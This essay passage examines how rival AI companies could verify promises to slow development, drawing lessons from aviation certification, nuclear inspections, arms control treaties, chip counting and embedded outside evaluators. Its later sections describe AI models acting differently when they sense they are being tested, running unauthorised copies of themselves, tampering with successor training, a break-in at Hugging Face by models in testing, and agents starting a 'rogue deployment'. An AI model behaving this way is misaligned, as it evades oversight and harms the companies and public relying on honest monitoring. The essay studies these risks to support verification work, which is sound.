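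Like the road test, Chiodo's remedy samples behavior when the model doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A verifier can at least test a released model through an anonymous account, much as the researchers could drive a car that was already on sale. For an unreleased model, the verifier would need A's help to place tests among the model's normal internal work, and would then have to make sure that A didn't mark them as tests.

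### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers because it lacks the staff to do it all. The Boeing employees who acted on its behalf were well placed to see problems because they knew the aircraft thoroughly and had excellent access to it. In earlier decades, the FAA appointed such people, and they reported directly to it. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

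The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials reviewing the aircraft did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while Boeing's safety analysis assumed four. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

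In 2020, Congress gave the FAA more say in the appointment of these representatives and made it illegal for manufacturers to interfere with their work. By then, regulators in other countries, who had traditionally relied heavily on the FAA's judgement, trusted it less. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did, and Europe carried out its own review before letting it fly again. B would probably also insist on its own review if it discovered that A's staff had supplied the verifier's conclusions.

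### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies that ran other American nuclear plants realised that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect every plant in the country.

Roughly every two years, a team from the institute spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, who watch the crew at work and know good practice from their own plants. The institute grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and reports to the company's chief executive. It doesn't publish the grades, but the chief executives have learned at private annual meetings how their plants compare. These meetings can be very uncomfortable for those whose plants rank lowest.

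The operators have unusually good reasons to take this seriously. An accident at any one plant would hurt every operator's reputation, and if the damage exceeded that plant's insurance, the Price-Anderson Act would require each operator to contribute more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank, but it also keeps the public from judging how strict the inspectors are.

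The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs the institute with the power to shut a plant down. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure accomplished much more once the plant was closed and losing money. The institute repeatedly criticised the plant during the 1980s, but its owner did too little in response. In March 1987 the commission ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The institute then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

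The United States has had no comparable reactor accident since Three Mile Island, and emergency shutdowns have become much rarer. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so it's hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the institute. AI companies share only some of the conditions that helped it:

| | Nuclear operators | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure | One accident could close every plant, and all would pay | One disaster could bring restrictions on all, but no law makes them share the cost |
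| Competition | In 1979 most were regional monopolies | They compete directly for customers, staff and the technical lead |
| Confidential grades | Rival executives learn them and the public doesn't | No common grading system |
| Insurance | A mutual insurer rewards good grades | No comparable common insurer |
| Regulator | Can shut a plant | Some state laws carry fines, but no US regulator licenses frontier training |

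Competition may be the most important difference. A utility in Georgia lost nothing when a plant in Pennsylvania learned to run more safely or more efficiently, so it gave up little by lending the plant an expert. If B lends its best engineer to inspect A, it may help a competitor and lose the engineer's time, while A has to worry about what the engineer will remember.

The lack of a regulator is also a serious problem. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find. Bogen said third-party assessment had already proved limited in finance and aviation.

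### Musk's proposal that rivals test each other's models

In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rival AI companies review one another's frontier models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He returned to the idea on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that Musk later qualified his "Dario is right" post, saying he agreed that AI posed major risks but did not agree with all of Amodei's plan for slowing down and regulating it.

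According to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026), the companies would be xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese developers. Before a company released a model, the others would test whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, or would deliberately deceive people. Abdullahi (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*, describes a shared "test harness", a set of safety tests that companies could run on each other's systems. Musk argued that companies currently judge the safety of their own models, and that competitors would raise the alarm if they saw a problem.

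In a small precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly opened models to each other for joint safety testing in the early summer of 2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* called this a rare collaboration at a time of fierce competition. But the models were already on the market, so neither company showed its rival an unreleased product.

Musk's plan has advantages. A couldn't shop for a lenient tester, because every rival would test its model, and the testers wouldn't depend on A's fees. They would also be among the few people competent to do the work. The biggest advantage for B is that it could believe a clean result because its own staff had produced it. Several testers would also find more problems than a single tester would. If each of four rivals had a 50 percent chance of spotting a dangerous ability and their tests were independent, the chance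 that at least one would spot it would be 94 percent.

But A would be handing its next product to the companies with the most to gain from copying or delaying it. Even with honest testers, if each of the four raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time, about 19 percent of safe models would face at least one. Dishonest testers could exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or go easy on A because A would soon be testing them. To limit exaggeration, the companies could require anyone who raises an alarm to hand over the exact test so that a neutral body could repeat it, though this wouldn't reveal faults that testers had agreed to overlook.

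Mutual testing would also show B how strong A's unreleased models are. *Racing to the Precipice* shows how such knowledge could tempt B to cut its own precautions. Yet B would learn little about whether A was pacing, because a test before release doesn't cover a model that A never plans to release, a training run that has just started, or a hidden data centre. And if companies know the shared tests in advance, they could train their models to pass them, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass laboratory emissions tests.

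One compromise, modeled on the nuclear institute, is for rivals to contribute expertise while a separate body runs the inspection. B could write secret tests and give them to a verifier, which would run them on A's model and tell B only whether it had passed. B would have to trust the verifier to run the tests properly, but could do a kind of back-check by occasionally asking it to test a model that B had deliberately made unsafe. A would still have to trust the verifier with its model, but would not have to trust its competitors with it.

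Including Chinese companies would make the plan more valuable but harder to arrange. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders looked unlikely to reach a sweeping AI deal at their meeting the following week.

### Rules against choosing a lenient auditor

If companies hire outside auditors instead, they can choose lenient ones. In the White House accord of 29 September, developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the Gujarat results support the concern.

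Anthropic has proposed legislation with a stronger rule, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The largest developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. To prevent what it calls "evaluator shopping", Anthropic also proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. A fee is itself a financial tie, so the rule would be stronger if every developer paid into a common pool that funded the evaluators, as in Gujarat.

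Suppose four qualified evaluators would catch and report a breach in any given month with probabilities of 90, 80, 60 and 20 percent. If A chooses its evaluator, it will pick the one at 20 percent. Random assignment raises the average to 62.5 percent, just above the 59 percent that the monthly model required for a decisive lead. But A will soon know which evaluator it got. If it got the lenient one, it can cheat for the rest of the assignment with only a 20 percent chance per month of being caught. Random assignment therefore needs back-checks too, ideally by a second team that A can't identify in advance.

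Changing evaluators every few months would limit how long A could benefit from a lucky assignment, but each new team would need time to learn how A works, and each change would let more people know its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year in complicated fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive. Assignments of that length probably suit AI as well, provided another team regularly repeats part of the work.

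## What arms control shows about verification between adversaries

In arms control, states worry about leaks much as company A does, because an inspector who enters a factory to look for banned missiles will also see the permitted ones. Hostile states have more to fear from each other than AI companies do, so the successes and failures of arms control give some idea of how much checking bitter rivals will accept.

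### The trade-off between transparency and security

States rarely agree to avoid an arms race, even though one is expensive and may leave both sides about where they started. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could remove the fear by letting its rival look everywhere. But the rival would then learn things it could use in a war or an arms race.

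An agreement therefore needs inspection that makes detection likely enough to deter cheating, but reveals so little that the inspecting side would rather keep the agreement than abandon it and exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection does both, the two sides won't reach an agreement.

The monthly model from earlier can illustrate this. With a δ of 0.9, pacing together is worth 4 a month to B, or 40 in total, and racing is worth 1 a month, or 10 in total. B will therefore walk out if A's secrets would add more than 30 to what it gets from a race. Suppose B can choose between three kinds of inspection:

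| Inspection of A | Monthly chance of catching a breach | Value of A's secrets to B in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | 20% | 0 |
| Visiting agreed rooms | 65% | 20 |
| Entering any room at any time | 95% | 50 |

If the gain from cheating is modest, the agreement needs only a 4 percent chance of detection, so watching from outside is enough. The required chance rises to 59 percent if cheating could win a decisive lead. Watching from outside is then too weak and unrestricted entry would tempt B to leave, but visits to agreed rooms would work. If those visits revealed secrets worth 35, nothing would work, and the companies would race even though both would be better off pacing.

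In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible when there are no secrets to protect, however tempting it is to cheat. Prospects for agreement are worse in the monthly model because a cheater gets a full month's head start even if detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman assume that a cheater can't achieve much before the other side detects the cheating and responds, which is more clearly true of battleships than of AI.

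Between the world wars, the great powers successfully limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have been convincing, and Britain resisted those partly because they would have shown how weak it was. Its Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to defend France, and worried that inspections would make France doubt that promise.

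An AI company that had fallen behind might resist inspection for a similar reason, especially if it was trying to raise money. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise expects it to be harder to monitor nuclear forces without compromising security when those forces are relatively small. Inspections of a small arsenal could reveal every missile in it.

Officials can also cite secrecy when they oppose an agreement for other reasons, so it is hard to know how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Vaynman also gives politics a large role in her later book, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leadership or social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

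The main agreements since then have handled the trade-off in very different ways:

| Agreement | What inspectors check | Who inspects | Main protection for secrets | How a serious breach came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | An international agency | Access mainly to declared sites | Inspections after a war, with help from national intelligence |
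| INF Treaty | Missiles and launchers | The rival state | A short list of sites, and sensors that reveal little | US intelligence |
| New START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | The rival state | Covers over the warheads | No large breach known |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals and the plants that make them | An international agency | The host can hide unrelated items | People were poisoned |
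| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody | No inspections | An accident and defectors |

### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A plant's operator records how much material it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between visits.

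The agency's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the smallest amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in the less enriched uranium that most power stations use. For each plant, the agency aims to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period.

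The timeliness goal is to notice a sudden theft or diversion soon enough to matter. According to guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection should take about as long as it would take to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The agency's traditional goals only roughly achieve this:

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
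|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that diverted plutonium metal could thus finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline for detecting the diversion. Measurement error is another weakness. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error. Inspectors use seals, cameras and more frequent accounting to make such losses easier to detect.

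Iraq avoided most of these checks by not declaring its weapons work. It had joined the treaty, and the agency regularly inspected its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some violations had taken place even in facilities under safeguards, where a 1991 IAEA record describes undeclared production and separation of plutonium.

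According to the IAEA, what little the inspectors knew beforehand about Iraq's hidden sites came from governments, which gave them edited versions of their own intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until the seventh inspection, in October 1991, and released considerably more information after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

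In 1993 the agency began a reform, Programme 93+2, to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the changes needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept it. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, because enrichment and plutonium work leave traces that are hard to clean up. Even with these powers, the strongest conclusion the agency draws about undeclared work is that it has found no indication of any.

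Iraq also shows that an inspected state can stop cheating and still have something to hide. By 1996 it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The fear had some basis, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

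Baker and colleagues note that the parties to an AI agreement could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. That would deter stalling, but the presumption could be wrong most of the time. Suppose 10 of 100 companies are cheating, and that 9 of the cheats and 27 of the 90 honest companies refuse an inspection to protect their secrets. Only a quarter of the refusals would then come from cheats. Baker and colleagues' other suggestion, to make the refusal itself a breach of procedure, seems safer because B could respond to the breach without claiming to know what A was hiding.

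### Missiles and covered warheads

The CIA recognised in 1951 that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but also expose more American secrets. The superpowers avoided the problem at first by limiting only what they could observe without inspections. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which had become available in between and let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission.

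Satellites couldn't reliably follow smaller missiles that moved on trucks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, including many of these, so it needed inspectors. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but later realised it couldn't accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American factories.

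Both sides signed the treaty understanding that some violations could escape its checks. They exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, inspected those sites at short notice, and watched each other destroy a total of 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each could also station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The factory at Votkinsk in Russia still made a permitted missile that looked like a banned one from the outside. American inspectors there checked departing vehicles large enough to carry the banned missile, using equipment that could distinguish the two without revealing the permitted missile's technical details.

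Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019 after the two countries failed to resolve the dispute, as the Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* recounts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is typically slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal fit that criticism, though governments also need time to learn whether they can repair a treaty.

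Longer-range weapons came under a series of agreements beginning with START I in 1991. The last of them, New START (2010), limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The parties exchanged data twice a year, gave each missile a unique identifier, and could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, inspectors chose a missile and the host opened its front section, with covers hiding the shape of the warheads. Inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked.

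Because inspectors chose the missile on arrival, a small number of visits was more useful. If a tenth of the declared warhead counts had been false, ten random checks in a year would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. In a similar check on company A, a verifier could pick a few training runs from a complete list after arriving, and count their operations without seeing the methods behind them.

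New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation. After that, the United States was much less sure of the facts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspectors who could open the missiles might have established the actual number.

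New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year without verification, but the United States apparently didn't reply in time. Less than a week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said it would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same, according to *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026). Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably did so has a similar condition, but Anthropic has no equivalent of the satellites Russia can use to observe the other side.

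Good verification helped nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia work while both governments wanted them, but it couldn't make the governments keep wanting them. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits such agreements with helping to reduce US and Russian stockpiles dramatically since the Cold War. As of December 2026, however, neither the INF Treaty nor any START agreement is in force. On 19 November, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement laid out no steps towards limits on their arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

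### Inspecting private chemical plants

AI companies have more in common with the chemical companies covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, than with missile bases. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, and a plant's methods may be valuable trade secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects military sites and, in a typical year before the pandemic, also inspected about 240 industrial ones. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared.

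The Chemical Weapons Convention protects unrelated secrets during its most sensitive inspections through a procedure called managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the convention. But if it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing there breaks the rules. A developer could similarly hide its customers' data or the design of its next model, provided it offered other evidence that the chips weren't being used for prohibited training.

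Any member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection at any location, declared or not. The organisation's governing council can block it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their reaching the country, and the inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime. Chemicals tend to leave traces that would survive the wait. A company could delete its computer records in minutes, so a similar rule for AI would need records that the company couldn't alter.

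No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but governments also have reasons not to demand one. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser will look foolish and may face a demand for an inspection in return.

Even serious suspicions have not led to a challenge inspection. In September 2017 the organisation confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. In March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The organisation confirmed which chemical had been used, but Britain never demanded a challenge inspection in Russia. An AI agreement that relied on B to formally accuse A might have the same weakness, so it would be wise to include some surprise inspections that nobody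 has to request.

### A prohibition without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

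The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

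The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest parallel in arms control to a published specification on its own. Anyone could read what the parties had promised, but each party judged its own compliance. The convention was the stronger commitment, since the Soviet Union couldn't rewrite it alone the way an AI company can rewrite its safety framework. The Soviet Union still violated it, in one of the largest breaches in the history of arms control.

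Without inspections, it was also hard for an honest party to prove its honesty. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he had believed it was continuing in secret. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in 1991. The belief that the other side was cheating made the Soviet programme easier to justify, though fear alone does not explain it.

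The parallel is weaker in other ways. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. The earlier whistleblower example gave each person an independent 0.1 percent chance per month of talking to an outsider. At that rate, at least one person in a group of 30,000 would almost certainly have talked in the first month. But most knew only part of the work, and they lived in a police state. An AI company can also divide up its secrets, but it can't stop its engineers from leaving the country or joining a competitor, so a secret on this scale would probably come out sooner.

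B can also test A's released models to see whether they follow A's specification, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could test its anthrax. The parallel therefore fits promises about training and internal use much better than promises about how a released model behaves. Despite the enormous Soviet violation, the prohibition may have restrained many other countries, but without inspections it is difficult to know how many.

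Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The United States argued that the inspections wouldn't reliably catch cheats and would endanger its defensive research and companies' commercial secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft failed both requirements. Members are still discussing verification. After a session in August 2026, they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

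In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) says that proposals for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons are disconnected from reality. The history of arms control gives some support to that view. But small laboratories are especially hard to find, while training a frontier model has so far taken a lot of very visible equipment.

### Can inspectors count AI?

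Inspectors who watch a crew destroy a missile know that one fewer exists, but an AI model survives as long as any copy remains. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If A promised to delete a dangerous model, B could hardly ever be sure that A had deleted every copy.

Data centres and chips are much easier to count. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city uses. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, much as spies could observe battleships. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. But 10,000 chips need only 15 megawatts and might fit in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

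Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing. Training a model and serving customers can use the same equipment, and a similar overlap between military and civilian uses defeated attempts to limit air forces between the world wars. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for governments, which may want to limit military competition in a technology without giving up its civilian benefits. AI companies that want to limit training face a similar dilemma, because they may train models and serve the customers who pay for that training in the same building on the same day.

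Supporters of compute verification often compare chips with nuclear material. The comparison is useful, but only up to a point:

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A small number of specialised plants | A small number of advanced factories |
| Counting | By weight, with measurement errors | One by one, with serial numbers |
| Dangerous amount | Set by physics and bomb design | Falls as algorithms improve |
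| Misuse | Usually requires moving or processing the material | Can happen without moving a chip |
| Traces | Radiation and particles that can last for years | Heat and power use while running, and records the owner may delete |

An inspector learns less from finding all of A's chips in place than from finding all of a plant's plutonium in place, because A might have spent the previous month using the chips for a prohibited training run.

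The agency's two goals would still be a good starting point. Suppose A and B treat 10²⁵ undeclared operations as their significant quantity. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would reach it in a month and 100,000 in three days. Monthly checks would barely catch the smaller diversion in time and would catch the larger one far too late, so the biggest data centres would need almost continuous monitoring. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train the same model by two-thirds within a year, 10,000 chips would need only ten days. The companies would therefore have to revise both goals regularly, whereas 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was decades ago.

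Secrets are also harder to separate from evidence in AI development than in arms control. An inspector can count warheads under covers, but the training code that would prove A's compliance may be what B wants to copy. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows the same trade-off between secrecy and verification. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sees a possible advantage over earlier arms control, because software can check private data and report only the result, while a human inspector remembers what they saw.

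### Rivals without spies

Governments could supplement inspections with their own intelligence, which helped expose Iraq's nuclear programme and Russia's cruise missile. AI companies have no equivalent. B can buy satellite photographs and talk to A's former employees, but it can't legally tap A's phones or recruit a spy in A's data centre.

A government could do some of this verification for the companies. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement, but warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would find it hard to check. If an intelligence agency told company B that company A had a hidden data centre, the agency might refuse to say how it knew. B would also have to consider whether the government favoured one of the companies.

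Companies have some advantages that hostile states lack. A court can order a company to hand over documents, while no court could have sent inspectors into Biopreparat. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between open societies, because rivals can learn more about each other without inspections. Two American companies are in a better position than the superpowers were, because journalists watch them and employees move between them. American and Chinese developers would lack much of that advantage.

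### How long the methods took to develop

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They could detect each other's explosions from far away but disagreed about how to measure their size, because the same explosion produces stronger or weaker seismic waves depending on the rock. A measurement error could make a permitted test look like a violation.

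The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, helped break the deadlock. In 1986 American scientists working with it set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site by arrangement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. The explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

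Both teams compared seismic readings with a more direct method. They buried a cable near the bomb and measured how fast the spreading shock wave crushed it, which indicated the size of the explosion. Because the cable might also pick up signals about the bomb's design, the sides had to agree on ways of blocking them. New verification rules followed in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

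Other methods took a long time too:

| Problem | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counting missiles without inspectors | Freeze proposal, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
| Inspecting intermediate-range missiles | First negotiations, 1980 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Finding undeclared nuclear work | Discoveries in Iraq, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, 1997 |
| Inspecting for biological weapons | Formal negotiations, 1995 | No agreement by December 2026 |

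Politics caused much of the delay. The INF negotiations moved quickly once Soviet leaders concluded that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspections and was partly protecting its own incompetence. AI verification might also move quickly if companies and governments wanted it. Harack thinks existing technology is good enough to start checking commercial models, but expects a more complete and robust system to take a few years. Companies that are only months ahead of their rivals may not want to wait that long.

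Like the American scientists in 1986, A and B don't need a treaty to begin. Each could run a small, harmless training job and let the other estimate its size with the methods they hope to use later. If the estimates were wrong by 30 percent, they would learn this before having to decide whether a 30 percent excess was cheating.

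## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let outside evaluators see models and records that they keep from the public. This was a simpler first step than measuring each other's training jobs. None of these arrangements checks a promise to pace AI development, because the companies haven't agreed on one, but they give company B some idea of what it would learn if company A allowed similar access.

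### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators used to do much of their testing shortly before a model's release, on its final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses too much. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. And a model may behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

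The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so a check just before release would have come too late. Apollo stands to benefit from the argument for embedded evaluators because it wants to be one, but the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

Timing also matters to B because late access delays detection. Suppose A promises not to start a larger training run before July, starts one in March anyway, and releases the model in December. If an evaluator first sees the model in December, the detection lag is nine months. In the monthly model, a head start of one month was sometimes enough to make cheating worthwhile.

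### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed all four companies at once. Each gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' defences.

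None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the release of its private information. METR gave each company a private report first, so companies could see the evaluators' findings before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies are hiding a breach. Fifty companies join a pilot like this one, including 10 of the 20, and those 10 leave when they see their private reports. The public gets clean reports on 40 companies and nothing on the other 60. The clean reports are still good evidence about the companies that stayed. But B can't tell the 10 that left from the 50 that never joined, so it knows only that a third of the 60 are hiding a breach. If exits were public, B could identify the 10 that left and would have reason to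 worry about them.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither easy to defend nor very relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with developers. Under the confidentiality rules METR described in February, staff should not comment on developers on the basis of private information, and even confirming that METR lacks access to something could be a slip. These rules make it easier for a company to give METR access. But B needs a comparison to decide whether A is holding back as much as B is.

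### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it has a contractual right, which it describes as narrow, to remove information from the public version. Its other evaluators, such as SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

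Giving up the veto was real progress, because a company could veto a review without leaving a public trace, and B could never have known how many reviews were missing. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still done under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

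A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms.

| | METR's pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
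|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most capable internal models and private company information | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training checkpoints, records and staff |
| Time and staff | Four weeks | Six staff, from October | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks from early December |
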